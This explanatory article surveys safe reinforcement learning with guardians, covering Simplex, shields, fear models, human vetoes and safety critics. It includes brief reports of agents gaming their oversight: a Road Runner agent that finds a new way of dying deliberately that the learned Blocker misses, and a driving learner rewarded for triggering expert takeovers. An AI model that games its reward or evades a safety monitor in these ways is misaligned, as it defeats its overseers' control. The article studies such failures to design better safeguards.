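# Safe reinforcement learning with a learned guardian that blocks or replaces risky actions

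## What does a guardian do for a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Safe reinforcement learning aims to keep the agent from doing damage, both while it learns and when it is in use. One approach pairs the agent with a guardian, a separate model or rule that judges each action the agent proposes and can block or replace it. The learned policy that proposes the actions is called the actor. This pairing grew out of robot control, and researchers have since adapted it to driving, treatment advice and language models. They call much the same design a safety critic, a blocker, a shield, a safety filter or a recovery policy, which makes the literature harder to search.

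### A robot, a room and a staircase

A wheeled robot has to cross a room to reach a door on the far side. Halfway across, on the left, a staircase with no railing leads down. Several times a second, the robot reads its sensors and sets its wheel speeds. The *state* is its position, heading and speed, computed from these readings, and an *action* is a setting of the wheel speeds. The *policy* maps states to actions. It is usually a neural network, and it often outputs probabilities over actions instead of a single choice. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number the designers chose, for example +10 for reaching the door and −0.1 for each step on the way, so that taking longer lowers the total.

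Reward measures a single step, while the *value* of a state s is the total reward the robot can expect from there onwards under its current policy, V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that a state can give little immediate reward and still have a high value, because good states usually follow it. For example, stepping onto the patch of floor just before the door gives a reward of −0.1, like any other step, but the value of that patch is close to 10.

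At the start the robot has no information about where the door is. It has to try actions whose results it cannot predict, which is called *exploration*, and then shift its policy towards the actions that led to reward. It also has to keep exploring for a while after it first reaches the door, since the first route it finds is rarely the shortest.

### Why reward is a poor teacher of rare disasters

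The reward so far leaves out the stairs. Adding a penalty of, say, −90 for a fall would not teach the robot to avoid its first fall, because it receives the penalty only after falling. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its surroundings will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result. This hardly matters in a video game, but a forty-kilo robot that falls down a staircase may not be able to try again.

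Saunders and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to avoid catastrophes after only a few of them. They used the Atari game Pong and counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle went near the bottom of the screen. At first, a human blocked every move that would cause one. The researchers then stopped the blocking and left only a penalty, which was larger than the total reward the agent could earn in an episode. The rate of catastrophes dropped to a low level but, as far as the researchers could see, did not fall further.

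They traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gradually loses what it learned about a kind of event once that event stops appearing in its training data. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of making a forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. With a blocker intercepting forbidden moves, an agent attempted 0.012 per episode during normal learning and 0.003 once the researchers froze its network. Removing the randomness from its choices raised the rate to 0.079 while learning continued, but stopped the attempts when the network was also frozen. The robot has a similar problem, because the better it gets at avoiding the stairs, the less often it has the experiences that taught it to avoid them.

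### One time step with a guardian

A guardian sits between the actor and the motors. One pass through the loop goes like this.

1. The robot is 40 centimetres from the top step and rolling towards it. The actor takes in this state and proposes an action: forward at half a metre per second.
2. The guardian takes in the state and the proposal and outputs a score, here an estimated 35% chance of a fall.
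3. The gate, usually nothing more than a threshold, compares the score with a limit that the designers have set, say 5%. The score is above the limit, so the gate stops the action.
4. The motors receive the fallback, which is whatever the designers have provided in place of a stopped action. Here it is a command to brake. Had the score been 2%, the actor's own command would have gone through unchanged.
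5. The system records the state, the proposal, the action it executed, the reward and any failure signal, meaning a record that something went wrong: a fall, a collision, a human veto or, in medicine, a patient's death.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from control engineering, splits a safety filter into the same parts under other names: a monitor, an intervention scheme and a fallback policy. According to the tutorial, for a system to stay safe indefinitely, it must start in a region where the fallback can keep it safe, and the filter must reject every action that fails the monitor's test. Braking within 40 centimetres saves the robot at half a metre per second, but that distance is probably too short at two metres per second on a polished floor, so the guardian would have to intervene earlier. This is why many learned guardians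 are safety critics, which estimate the discounted chance of failure at any later time after a given action in a given state, since an estimate for the next instant alone would come too late.

The gate can let a dangerous action through (a miss) or block a safe one (a false alarm). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and if it is too low, the robot can't get past the staircase at all. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn its task. With their learned "Blocker" in place, an agent mastered Pong without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, a more complicated game, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

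### Four choices that set designs apart

Guardians differ in where their information about danger comes from. Saunders and colleagues trained theirs on a person's vetoes, which provide examples of dangerous actions without letting the disasters happen but take hours of human attention. Other guardians learn from recorded failures, so failures have to happen first. A shield in the strict sense needs no failures, because software derives it from a formal model of the environment and a safety rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a small grid world with a slippery cliff above lava. The software computes once, before any training, how likely each action is to lead to the lava even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, and it rules out actions that are too risky. This requires a correct model of the environment, which nobody has for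 most staircases and nearly all patients.

Designs also differ in what the guardian observes. A guardian that receives only the state can detect that the robot is close to the stairs, but not whether the robot is proposing to turn away or drive on. Wang and colleagues allow for both this kind of monitor and one that also receives the proposed action. Some guardians use a history of readings instead of a single one, and some get better information than the agent does. The Blocker, for example, used the full Atari images, while the agent received a shrunken version. The guardian is still limited by its sensors. Training can't correct its score if the robot's camera sits too high to show the top step.

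A guardian can step in before or after the agent chooses an action. The grid-world shield acts before, by removing forbidden actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) also describes a shield that lets the agent propose an action and corrects it if necessary, so the learner needs no knowledge of the shield. But the learner then never has to be safe by itself, and its finished policy is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. The shield therefore has to stay on after training, even if removing it would save computing time.

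The guardian's last step is to replace the blocked action. The formula in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero, rescales the rest to add up to one, and uses a default policy if no action is left. Wang and colleagues compare two options for systems that move continuously. Switching to a separate fallback controller at the last moment interferes least in principle, but if the actor keeps steering toward the edge of the safe region, control switches back and forth between the two and the motion becomes erratic. Computing the smallest correction that keeps the system safe gives smoother motion. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that, in practice, the guardian also needs up-to-date sensor estimates, rules for giving control back to the actor, and a further fallback in case the search for a corrected action finds none.

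### Penalties and average limits

Designers can also discourage falls through the penalty alone, without a guardian. A fall loses the robot 90 points and forfeits the 10 for the door, so it leaves the robot about 100 points worse off than an arrival. Suppose the route along the edge of the stairs saves ten steps, or one point. A robot that maximises reward will then take that route whenever the risk of a fall is below one in a hundred. A bigger penalty lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it, and may lead the robot to stay in its corner. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained training, penalty methods often need large coefficients that depend on the problem, and these can make the learning signal noisier and the behaviour overcautious.

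A more principled alternative is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard formal description of a task like the robot's: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards and the discount factor. The constrained version adds a cost, separate from the reward, and a ceiling on it. If a fall has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, the problem reads

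maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c(π) its expected total cost and d the ceiling. Many training methods subtract the cost from the reward with a multiplier λ, raising λ when the policy goes over the ceiling and lowering it when there is room to spare. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, interpret λ as the "price" of a violation. The designers no longer have to guess a penalty. They choose a tolerable rate of falls, and the algorithm looks for the penalty that produces it.

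The ceiling applies to an average, though. Suppose the edge route ends in a fall 4% of the time, the long way round never does, and d is 0.01. Ignoring discounting, the best policy takes the edge route on a quarter of its crossings, so the robot falls down the stairs on an average of one crossing in a hundred, which exactly meets the constraint. The rate can be higher while λ is still adjusting.

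Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels of safety: a method can encourage a system to respect a limit, ensure that it does so with a stated probability, or guarantee it at every step. They place penalties and limits on expected cost at the lowest level. Guardians are meant to reach a higher level, because they can block or replace each action before the agent takes it. Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often enforce every-step limits with an outside mechanism such as a safety filter. However, a learned guardian that misses one dangerous action in fifty does not provide an every-step guarantee.

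### One word, four meanings

"The guardian let the action through" can mean quite different things, depending on the paper.

A guardian may let an action through because a model predicted no failure. Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, built such a predictor for a robot that steers a guidewire through models of the brain's veins. They first trained the navigation policy, then collected its successful and failed runs in simulation and trained a separate network to estimate the chance of failure within the next 20 control steps. An estimate of 0.50 triggers an on-screen warning. If the estimate stays above 0.80 for six steps in a row, the system pulls the wire back for ten steps. The researchers call this a "failure predictor" and don't use the word "guardian". They describe the retraction as a proof of concept,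 not a validated safety controller.

The guardian in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) detects unfamiliar situations by classifying whether a combination of patient state and treatment lies within the region that hospital records cover. Passing this test is little evidence that a treatment is safe, since doctors sometimes did harmful things often enough for the records to cover them, so Yan and colleagues add separate limits on safety costs. Their guardian restricts which policies the training procedure may choose and never intervenes at the bedside. They contrast it with shields that correct actions as they happen.

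In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021), the guardian is an expert paired with a switch that lets it take over from the learner, as a driving instructor would. The switch checks how probable the learner's proposed action would be under the expert's own policy. If that probability falls below a set level, the expert drives instead. This check measures disagreement with the expert, which is a decent proxy for danger as long as the expert is good, and the method assumes that a good expert already exists. The learner also has an incentive to drive badly enough to trigger a takeover, because it can then collect the expert's high rewards. To counter this, Peng and colleagues limit the number of interventions with a constraint of the kind described above.

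Finally, the guardian can be a fixed rule that corrects actions. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a function written in advance to mark every action in every state as permitted or forbidden. The guardian replaces a forbidden proposal with the nearest permitted action, and only the executed action goes into the learner's memory. Because the guardian doesn't learn or estimate anything, it never misjudges an action by its own rule. But if whoever wrote the rule forgot about the staircase, the guardian lets the robot drive down it.

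## How did robot control arrive at a learned guardian?

The guardian originated in factory software. In the 1990s, engineers wanted to replace a running machine's control program with a better one without stopping production or having to trust that the new program was free of errors. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, presented a solution that became known as the Simplex architecture. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied it to a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

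### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" set out the general principle. An established way to make software dependable was to have several teams write the same program and take a majority vote among the programs' outputs. Sha argued that this can make matters worse, because the teams must share one budget. In Foo's slides on the paper, the model behind this argument gives reliability over a fixed period as R = e^(−C/E), where C is the program's complexity and E is the effort put into it. With C = 1 and E = 10, a single team reaches a reliability of 0.90. Three teams with a third of the effort each reach only 0.74, and a majority vote raises this to 0.83, even on the generous assumption that their errors are independent. Sha recommended putting the effort into a small, reliable core that covers only the critical functions.

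Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a slow sorting program that programmers can prove correct and a fast one that they can't. They can still use the fast program if the computer checks that the result is in order and runs the slow program when the result is wrong or late. It may be impossible to tell whether a motor command is correct, so Sha proposes checking whether the simple controller could still recover the system after the command. The system rejects the command if the simple controller might not be able to, and otherwise allows it without knowing whether it is correct.

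Simplex has a high-performance controller that runs the machine most of the time, a high-assurance controller that stands by, and decision logic that switches between them. These correspond to the actor, the fallback and the gate. Foo's slides already list neural networks among the hard-to-verify techniques designers could use in the high-performance controller.

Like the guardian near the stairs, the switch has to act early. Limits on engine speed, tilt and so on define a region of allowed states, but switching at its edge would be too late. Sha used a smaller region inside it, the *recovery region*, from which the simple controller can always bring the machine back. For machines that behave roughly linearly, engineers can compute this region as an ellipsoid. They look for a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target state that keeps shrinking while the simple controller is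 running. A machine that starts inside the ellipsoid then stays inside and moves towards the target. The decision logic switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the ellipsoid.

Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777. Engineers developed its normal flight controller specifically for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the 777 within the conditions that the older control laws can handle. The untrusted component can also be a person. Sha describes patients who press a button to give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify how the patient will behave, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

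All this depends on a proof about the simple controller and on an accurate description of the machine. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace the advance proof, so designers can use a more powerful fallback that they could not verify beforehand. A broken part changes how the machine responds, so the old recovery region may no longer apply. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, added a monitor for such changes and a more robust fallback, which can handle some but not all physical failures.

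### Retraining the actor and handing back control

In the original Simplex, a single bad command disabled the high-performance controller until someone manually switched it back on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning as the high-performance controller, and added a way to retrain it after a mistake and a rule for giving it back control.

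Their simulated rover switches between the network and the simple controller at two different distances from an obstacle. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, the rover needs v²/2a = 20 centimetres to stop. A safety distance adds another 20 centimetres, and one more centimetre allows for obstacles that stick out between the sensors' lines of sight. At top speed, the simple controller therefore takes over if the network's next command would bring the rover within 41 centimetres of an obstacle. It brakes to a halt, turns in a safe direction and drives on. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away. The 40-centimetre gap, which the rover covers in five time steps at full speed, keeps control from switching back and forth.

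While the simple controller drives, the network keeps proposing actions in "shadow mode". A simulation computes where each proposal would have led one step later, and the training algorithm uses the result to update the network, with a large penalty for proposals that would have triggered a switch. The network can therefore learn from bad proposals without the rover carrying them out.

The simple controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues tested the network alone from 1,000 starting positions, before and after retraining. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, the numbers were 8 and 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrates on the situations that the network handles badly. The obstacles were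 in the same places during training and testing, but the researchers report that the network also performed well, though not perfectly, on random obstacle fields absent from its training.

The second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback is much weaker than a brake because no controller can take insulin back out of the body. The simple controller can only turn off the pump, and it has to do so while that is still enough. When the test started with a deliberately under-trained network, the simple controller took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

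Phan and colleagues also found that what the network learns from an intervention matters a great deal. They trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum in two ways. In the first, the guardian replaced every unrecoverable action, and the network learned only from the replacement. In tests, all 1,000 runs of these networks ended in an unrecoverable action, after about 15 steps on average. In the second, the network received a penalty for its own bad proposal, and the simple controller brought the run to a safe end. These networks completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. The first networks probably failed because training never penalized their bad proposals.

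### Shields: a model, a rule and a game

With Simplex, engineers have to design a fallback and work out its recovery region for each machine. Shielding automates much of this work by using software to derive the shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The standard example, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and must learn to keep the heater's energy use low, without knowing how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

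The designers write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps. A third line, not printed here, requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for as long. The model contains only what is relevant to the rule and leaves out the heater. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open.

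The software then treats the problem as a game between the controller, which sets the valve, and an adversary, which picks the flows. It marks all states that break the rule, then marks every state from which the adversary can force the game into a marked state, and repeats this second step until there is nothing left to mark. An action is safe if it can't lead to a marked state. The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

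The finished shield stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, and when the water gets too low, it opens the valve until the level reaches 4 litres. Both numbers follow from the three-second minimum between valve changes and were not written into the rule. After the valve opens, the tank can gain 6 litres before the valve may close again, which takes the level from 93 to 99. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may reopen, which takes the level from 4 to 1.

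A shield that corrects the learner's choices, instead of restricting its options in advance, can also accept a ranked list of actions and take the first safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best route. In a driving simulation, a shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

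The guarantee holds at every step from the start of training, for any learning algorithm. But it applies only as long as the environment does nothing that the model rules out. In the game, any such departure counts as a win for the controller, so the software makes no provision for it. If the tank springs a leak and loses 3 litres a second, the shield will still let the agent close the valve at 5 litres, and the tank will run dry. The model can be coarse and doesn't need probabilities, but it has to allow for everything that could happen.

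*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviews the method in *Communications of the ACM* and distinguishes absolute guarantees, like the one for the tank, from probabilistic ones. A drone in gusty wind may have no action that is safe against every gust. A probabilistic shield therefore allows an action if the chance of a crash within a set number of steps stays below a threshold, provided the drone flies as safely as possible afterwards.

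A shield that doesn't keep track of past risks can let an agent exceed the limit on total risk. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and a limit of 10%. At each step, the agent can choose between an action without risk and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The shield allows the risky action every time, because an agent that took it once and then played safe would stay within the limit. An agent that takes it at all four steps has a 34% chance of disaster. Shields that keep track of past risks avoid this, but they tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

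Some tolerance for risk can still be useful. In a simulation where the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course at each step, agents whose shields accepted a risk of 3% or 5% learned faster and earned more reward than agents with a zero-risk shield or no shield. The zero-risk shield led to the fewest violations, but it sent the drone on a long detour around the buildings.

In their review, Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle models with billions of states, though real applications may need far larger ones. Researchers first tried shielded reinforcement learning on computer games and have only recently moved on to robotics and driving. According to the review, how to obtain a reliable model of the world is still an open question.

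### Learning to predict danger

An agent without a model can still learn about danger from its own accidents. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) trained a second network, the "fear model", to predict whether a state would lead to a catastrophe within the next few steps. This requires only that a person or program can recognise a catastrophe after it happens.

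After each accident, the algorithm stores the last k states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe. The fear model trains on equal numbers of both. The dangerous states are stored separately so that they stay in the training data even when accidents become rare. This is meant to counter the catastrophic forgetting that Saunders and colleagues also observed in Pong.

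The fear model doesn't block anything. The agent uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward Q of each action in each state. Normally, the training target for this estimate is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best next action. Lipton and colleagues subtract a penalty from it. Leaving out discounting, the target becomes

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where s′ is the state that the action led to, F(s′) is the predicted probability of a catastrophe and λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent can still walk into danger, but it learns to expect less from doing so.

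In the simplest test, an agent on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. An ordinary agent quickly learned to stay away from the edge, but with further training it began always walking uphill, and fell. All agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

The choice of k mattered in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With k = 5, the fear model sometimes warned only during the last five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to save it, so the researchers had to raise k to 20. Simplex has the same difficulty with its switching point, but there engineers can calculate the recovery region, while Lipton and colleagues had to find k by trial and error.

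Safety results on Atari games were mixed. In Asteroids, agents with a fear model scored higher and died less often. In Seaquest, they scored higher but died about as often as before, and Lipton and colleagues suspect the agents were trading lives for points. The researchers also proved that the penalty lowers average reward by at most λε if the best policy enters dangerous states with a probability of at most ε and rewards lie between 0 and 1. However, this bound does not limit the number of catastrophes.

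### The human veto

Intrinsic fear needs catastrophes to learn from, but Saunders and colleagues used a person's vetoes as examples instead. For the first four and a half hours of training, the game ran slowly while one of two researchers watched every frame and blocked any catastrophic action. The system recorded each state, the proposed action and whether the researcher blocked it. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

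| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Fallback | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Move up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Same action without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Agent dies on Level 1 | Agent has to choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

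Without any oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The researchers had chosen catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent, so the overseer had to recognise danger but didn't need to be good at the game. This makes the tasks easier than many real ones, such as driving on an icy road, where a driver who is going too fast has to slow down well before the last moment.

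The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with. It even stopped every attempt by an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker for Road Runner was less successful. Agents in this game can learn to die at the right moment so that they replay part of Level 1, where points are easier to get than on Level 2. An early Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently failed to block this because the position looked different from its training examples. The death rate rose almost to the level seen without oversight.

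The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker. This reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They could make this repair only because deaths in Road Runner are harmless and they could watch videos of them afterwards.

Human time is the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues calculate it as

C = t × ρ × N,

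where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, though, ρ rose to about 100,000. Had the agent been this careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Space Invaders came close to having this problem. After a few vetoes at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and rarely went near the other two. The researchers estimated that labelling would take 70 hours, and avoided this by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, they put the cost at a year or more.

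Later researchers tried to help the actor learn more from each intervention. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a method by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier trained with human help detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy learned from human demonstrations. The actor also learns from this policy's actions. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the human's correction doesn't have to be good.

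Other groups trained safety critics on recorded failures instead of human labels, and Recovery RL combined such a critic with a learned recovery policy. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an intervention agent alongside a robot's policy. The agent decides when to step in, which action to take instead and when to return control, but a person still stands by to take over if it fails.

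## How does a guardian learn danger from past failures?

An accident log records when a robot fell, but usually not which action made the fall unavoidable. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* gives the example of a chain of states in which every action leads to the next state and only the last state is unsafe. Blocking the final action would not help, because any replacement would lead to the same unsafe state. The mistake was entering the chain. Training a guardian on recorded failures therefore requires deciding how much blame to assign to each earlier step. One common method gives the same label to every step within a fixed time before the failure. The other, training a safety critic, assigns blame backward from the failure one step at a time, reducing it at each step.

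### Labelling the last steps before a failure

The fear model that Lipton and colleagues trained on Atari games is an early classifier with a time window. A recent one is the failure predictor for guidewires in the brain's veins, which Robertshaw and colleagues published in October 2026. Its training data came from a finished navigation policy. For a run that failed at step t_f, the researchers labelled each step t as follows:

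y = 1 if 0 < t_f − t ≤ H, and y = 0 otherwise.

H is 20, so the last 20 steps before a failure, a little under three seconds, count as dangerous. All earlier steps and every step of a successful run get a 0.

The predictor receives the positions of three points near the tip of the wire, the target, the last action, the changes since the previous step and a number for how far the run has progressed. It is a recurrent network, which carries a memory of the whole run from step to step. H therefore limits how far ahead the predictor looks, but not how far back. Its output is the estimated failure probability q. Training minimises the cross-entropy between labels and estimates, averaged over all steps:

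loss = −[w₁ · y · log q + w₀ · (1 − y) · log(1 − q)].

The weights w₁ and w₀ in the loss compensate for the small number of dangerous steps. With both weights at 1, an estimate of 0.9 at a dangerous step gives a loss of 0.11, and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The researchers also assigned whole runs, not single steps, to the training and test data. Neighbouring steps of one run are nearly identical, so splitting them between the two sets would have made the test too easy.

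The predictor was then tested in simulation on the veins it had trained on and on a second set. Task A is the lower, more winding part of the route.

| Veins and task | Failed runs with a warning | Successful runs with a false alarm | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training veins, task A | 36 of 36 | 5 of 214 | 23 steps |
| Training veins, task B | 4 of 4 | 2 of 246 | 22 steps |
| New veins, task A | 144 of 145 | 7 of 105 | 27 steps |
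| New veins, task B | 21 of 21 | 2 of 229 | 22 steps |

These are very good numbers, though four detected failures out of four are still compatible with a true detection rate of 51%. Some of the accuracy may also come from elapsed time, because the predictor gets the run's progress as an input. The simulated test runs could last up to 450 steps, or about a minute, while successful runs took 10 to 13 seconds on average, so a run that is still going after 57 seconds is very likely to fail by running out of time. Retraining the predictor without that input would show how much it has learned about guidewires.

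The predictor did worse on 20 runs with a real wire in printed models of the veins. Its estimates rose during successful runs as well as before failures. In task A, the average estimate was above the warning level of 0.50 for much of the later part of successful runs. Robertshaw and colleagues attribute this to differences in the wire's motion, the timing or the coordinates between simulation and the physical setup. They also caution that the predictor learned from the failures of one family of controllers and may not recognise those of another. Any guardian that watches a learning actor faces the same risk, because the actor may find new ways to fail.

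The window is a crude way to label danger. The 20th step before a failure is labeled dangerous and the 21st safe, even if the wire barely moved between them. Every step of a run that nearly failed but recovered is also labeled safe. Designers also have to guess the window length H. If H is too short, the warning comes too late, as in the Cart-Pole experiment, and if it is too long, the classifier learns to flag harmless steps as dangerous.

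### Passing the blame back

A safety critic has no window. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one with the equation

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)].

Q(s, a) is the estimated danger of taking action a in state s. The failure signal c is 1 if s is a failure, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the run, so the factor (1 − c) removes the rest of the equation and a failed state always has the value 1. In every other state, the danger is that of the next state s′ and next action a′, averaged (E) over everything that could happen next and reduced slightly by the discount factor γ. This γ works like the discount factor for rewards, but designers set it separately.

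Training starts with arbitrary estimates. For each recorded step, the algorithm computes the right-hand side using the critic's current estimate for the following step, and moves the left-hand side towards the result. After the first fall, the critic learns that the last action was dangerous, then that the one before it was, and so on. To keep training stable, the algorithm computes the right-hand side with an older copy of the network that changes slowly. The critic can now learn from near misses too, because if a run passes through a state from which other runs fell, its earlier steps inherit some of that danger even though the run itself ended well.

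### The discount factor sets the stopping distance

Suppose the robot from the staircase example is rolling towards the top of the stairs and will certainly fall k time steps from now unless it is stopped. The critic's value is 1 at the fall, γ one time step earlier, γ² two time steps earlier and γᵏ now. A gate with a threshold of 0.3 stops the robot as soon as γᵏ exceeds 0.3. With γ = 0.9, this gives 11 time steps of warning, because 0.9¹¹ is 0.31 and 0.9¹² is 0.28. With γ = 0.8, it gives only 5, because 0.8⁵ is 0.33 and 0.8⁶ is 0.26.

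If the robot acts ten times a second and drives at half a metre per second, it covers 5 centimetres per step. The first critic intervenes 55 centimetres from the edge and the second at 25 centimetres. A robot that needs 30 centimetres to brake will therefore fall down the stairs with the second critic, even though that critic has learned the danger perfectly. Engineers calculate the intervention distance in a Simplex system from speed and braking power, whereas in a safety critic it follows from two settings that seem unrelated to braking.

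Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, used the same equation and tuned both settings for each task. Applying the γᵏ calculation to some of their settings gives these warning times for a certain failure:

| Task | γ | Threshold | Steps of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a point past obstacles | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Steering a point through a maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Pulling out a block without toppling others | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
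| The same with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles by camera | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |

A few steps were often enough for these slow tasks, but not always. In the block task without the moving obstacle, the recovery policy was already in control during about 95% of the violations. In those cases, the critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy couldn't avoid the violation.

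A γ close to 1 would give much earlier warnings. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critics and found that a higher γ made the predicted danger rise more gradually on the way to an obstacle. But when γ was too high, it spread so far that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart.

Researchers often call the critic's value a probability of failure, which is strictly true only when γ = 1. Otherwise the value combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would come. With γ = 0.9, a value of about 0.31 can mean a certain fall in 11 steps or a 35% chance of a fall at the next step. The robot should probably brake in both cases, but a person who sees only the number can't tell which it is.

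### Danger depends on who acts next

The equation includes the next action a′, so the value of an action depends on which policy acts afterwards. Suppose a careful turn takes the robot alongside the stairs, where a beginner would drive over the edge half the time. With γ = 0.9, the beginner's actions there have an average value of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which gives the careful turn a value of 0.9 × 0.45 ≈ 0.41. A gate with a threshold of 0.3 would block it. If the policy that acts next never drives over the edge, the same turn has a value of 0.

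Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a critic overestimates risk if it trains on everything the actor has done, including its random early attempts. But the critic also needs examples of danger, which a careful actor rarely provides. They therefore pass the actor's proposals through the gate, record new runs with this guarded policy and train the critic on those. During this phase they favor actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, since the results show most clearly where the boundary lies. This training takes place in an environment where failures do little harm, such as a simulation. The actor then moves on to the real task with the critic in place.

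A critic trained this way estimates the danger of an action assuming the gate will stay in place afterwards. If someone later removes the gate, the estimates become too low. The same can happen if someone replaces the fallback with a weaker one.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that, during the new task, the discounted probability of failure stays below the threshold ε. The proof needs four assumptions:

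1. The critic's estimates are exact for every state and action in its experience.
2. Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above ε.
3. The training data cover all states and actions that come up in the new task.
4. Every safe state offers at least one action that leads to another safe state.

The researchers say they make these assumptions only for the proof, not in their experiments. Finite data can't satisfy the first assumption. The second is false if, for example, ε is 5% and the floor by the stairs gives the robot a 1% chance of slipping over the edge. The third fails as soon as the new task takes the robot somewhere it hasn't been.

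### Rare dangers and false alarms

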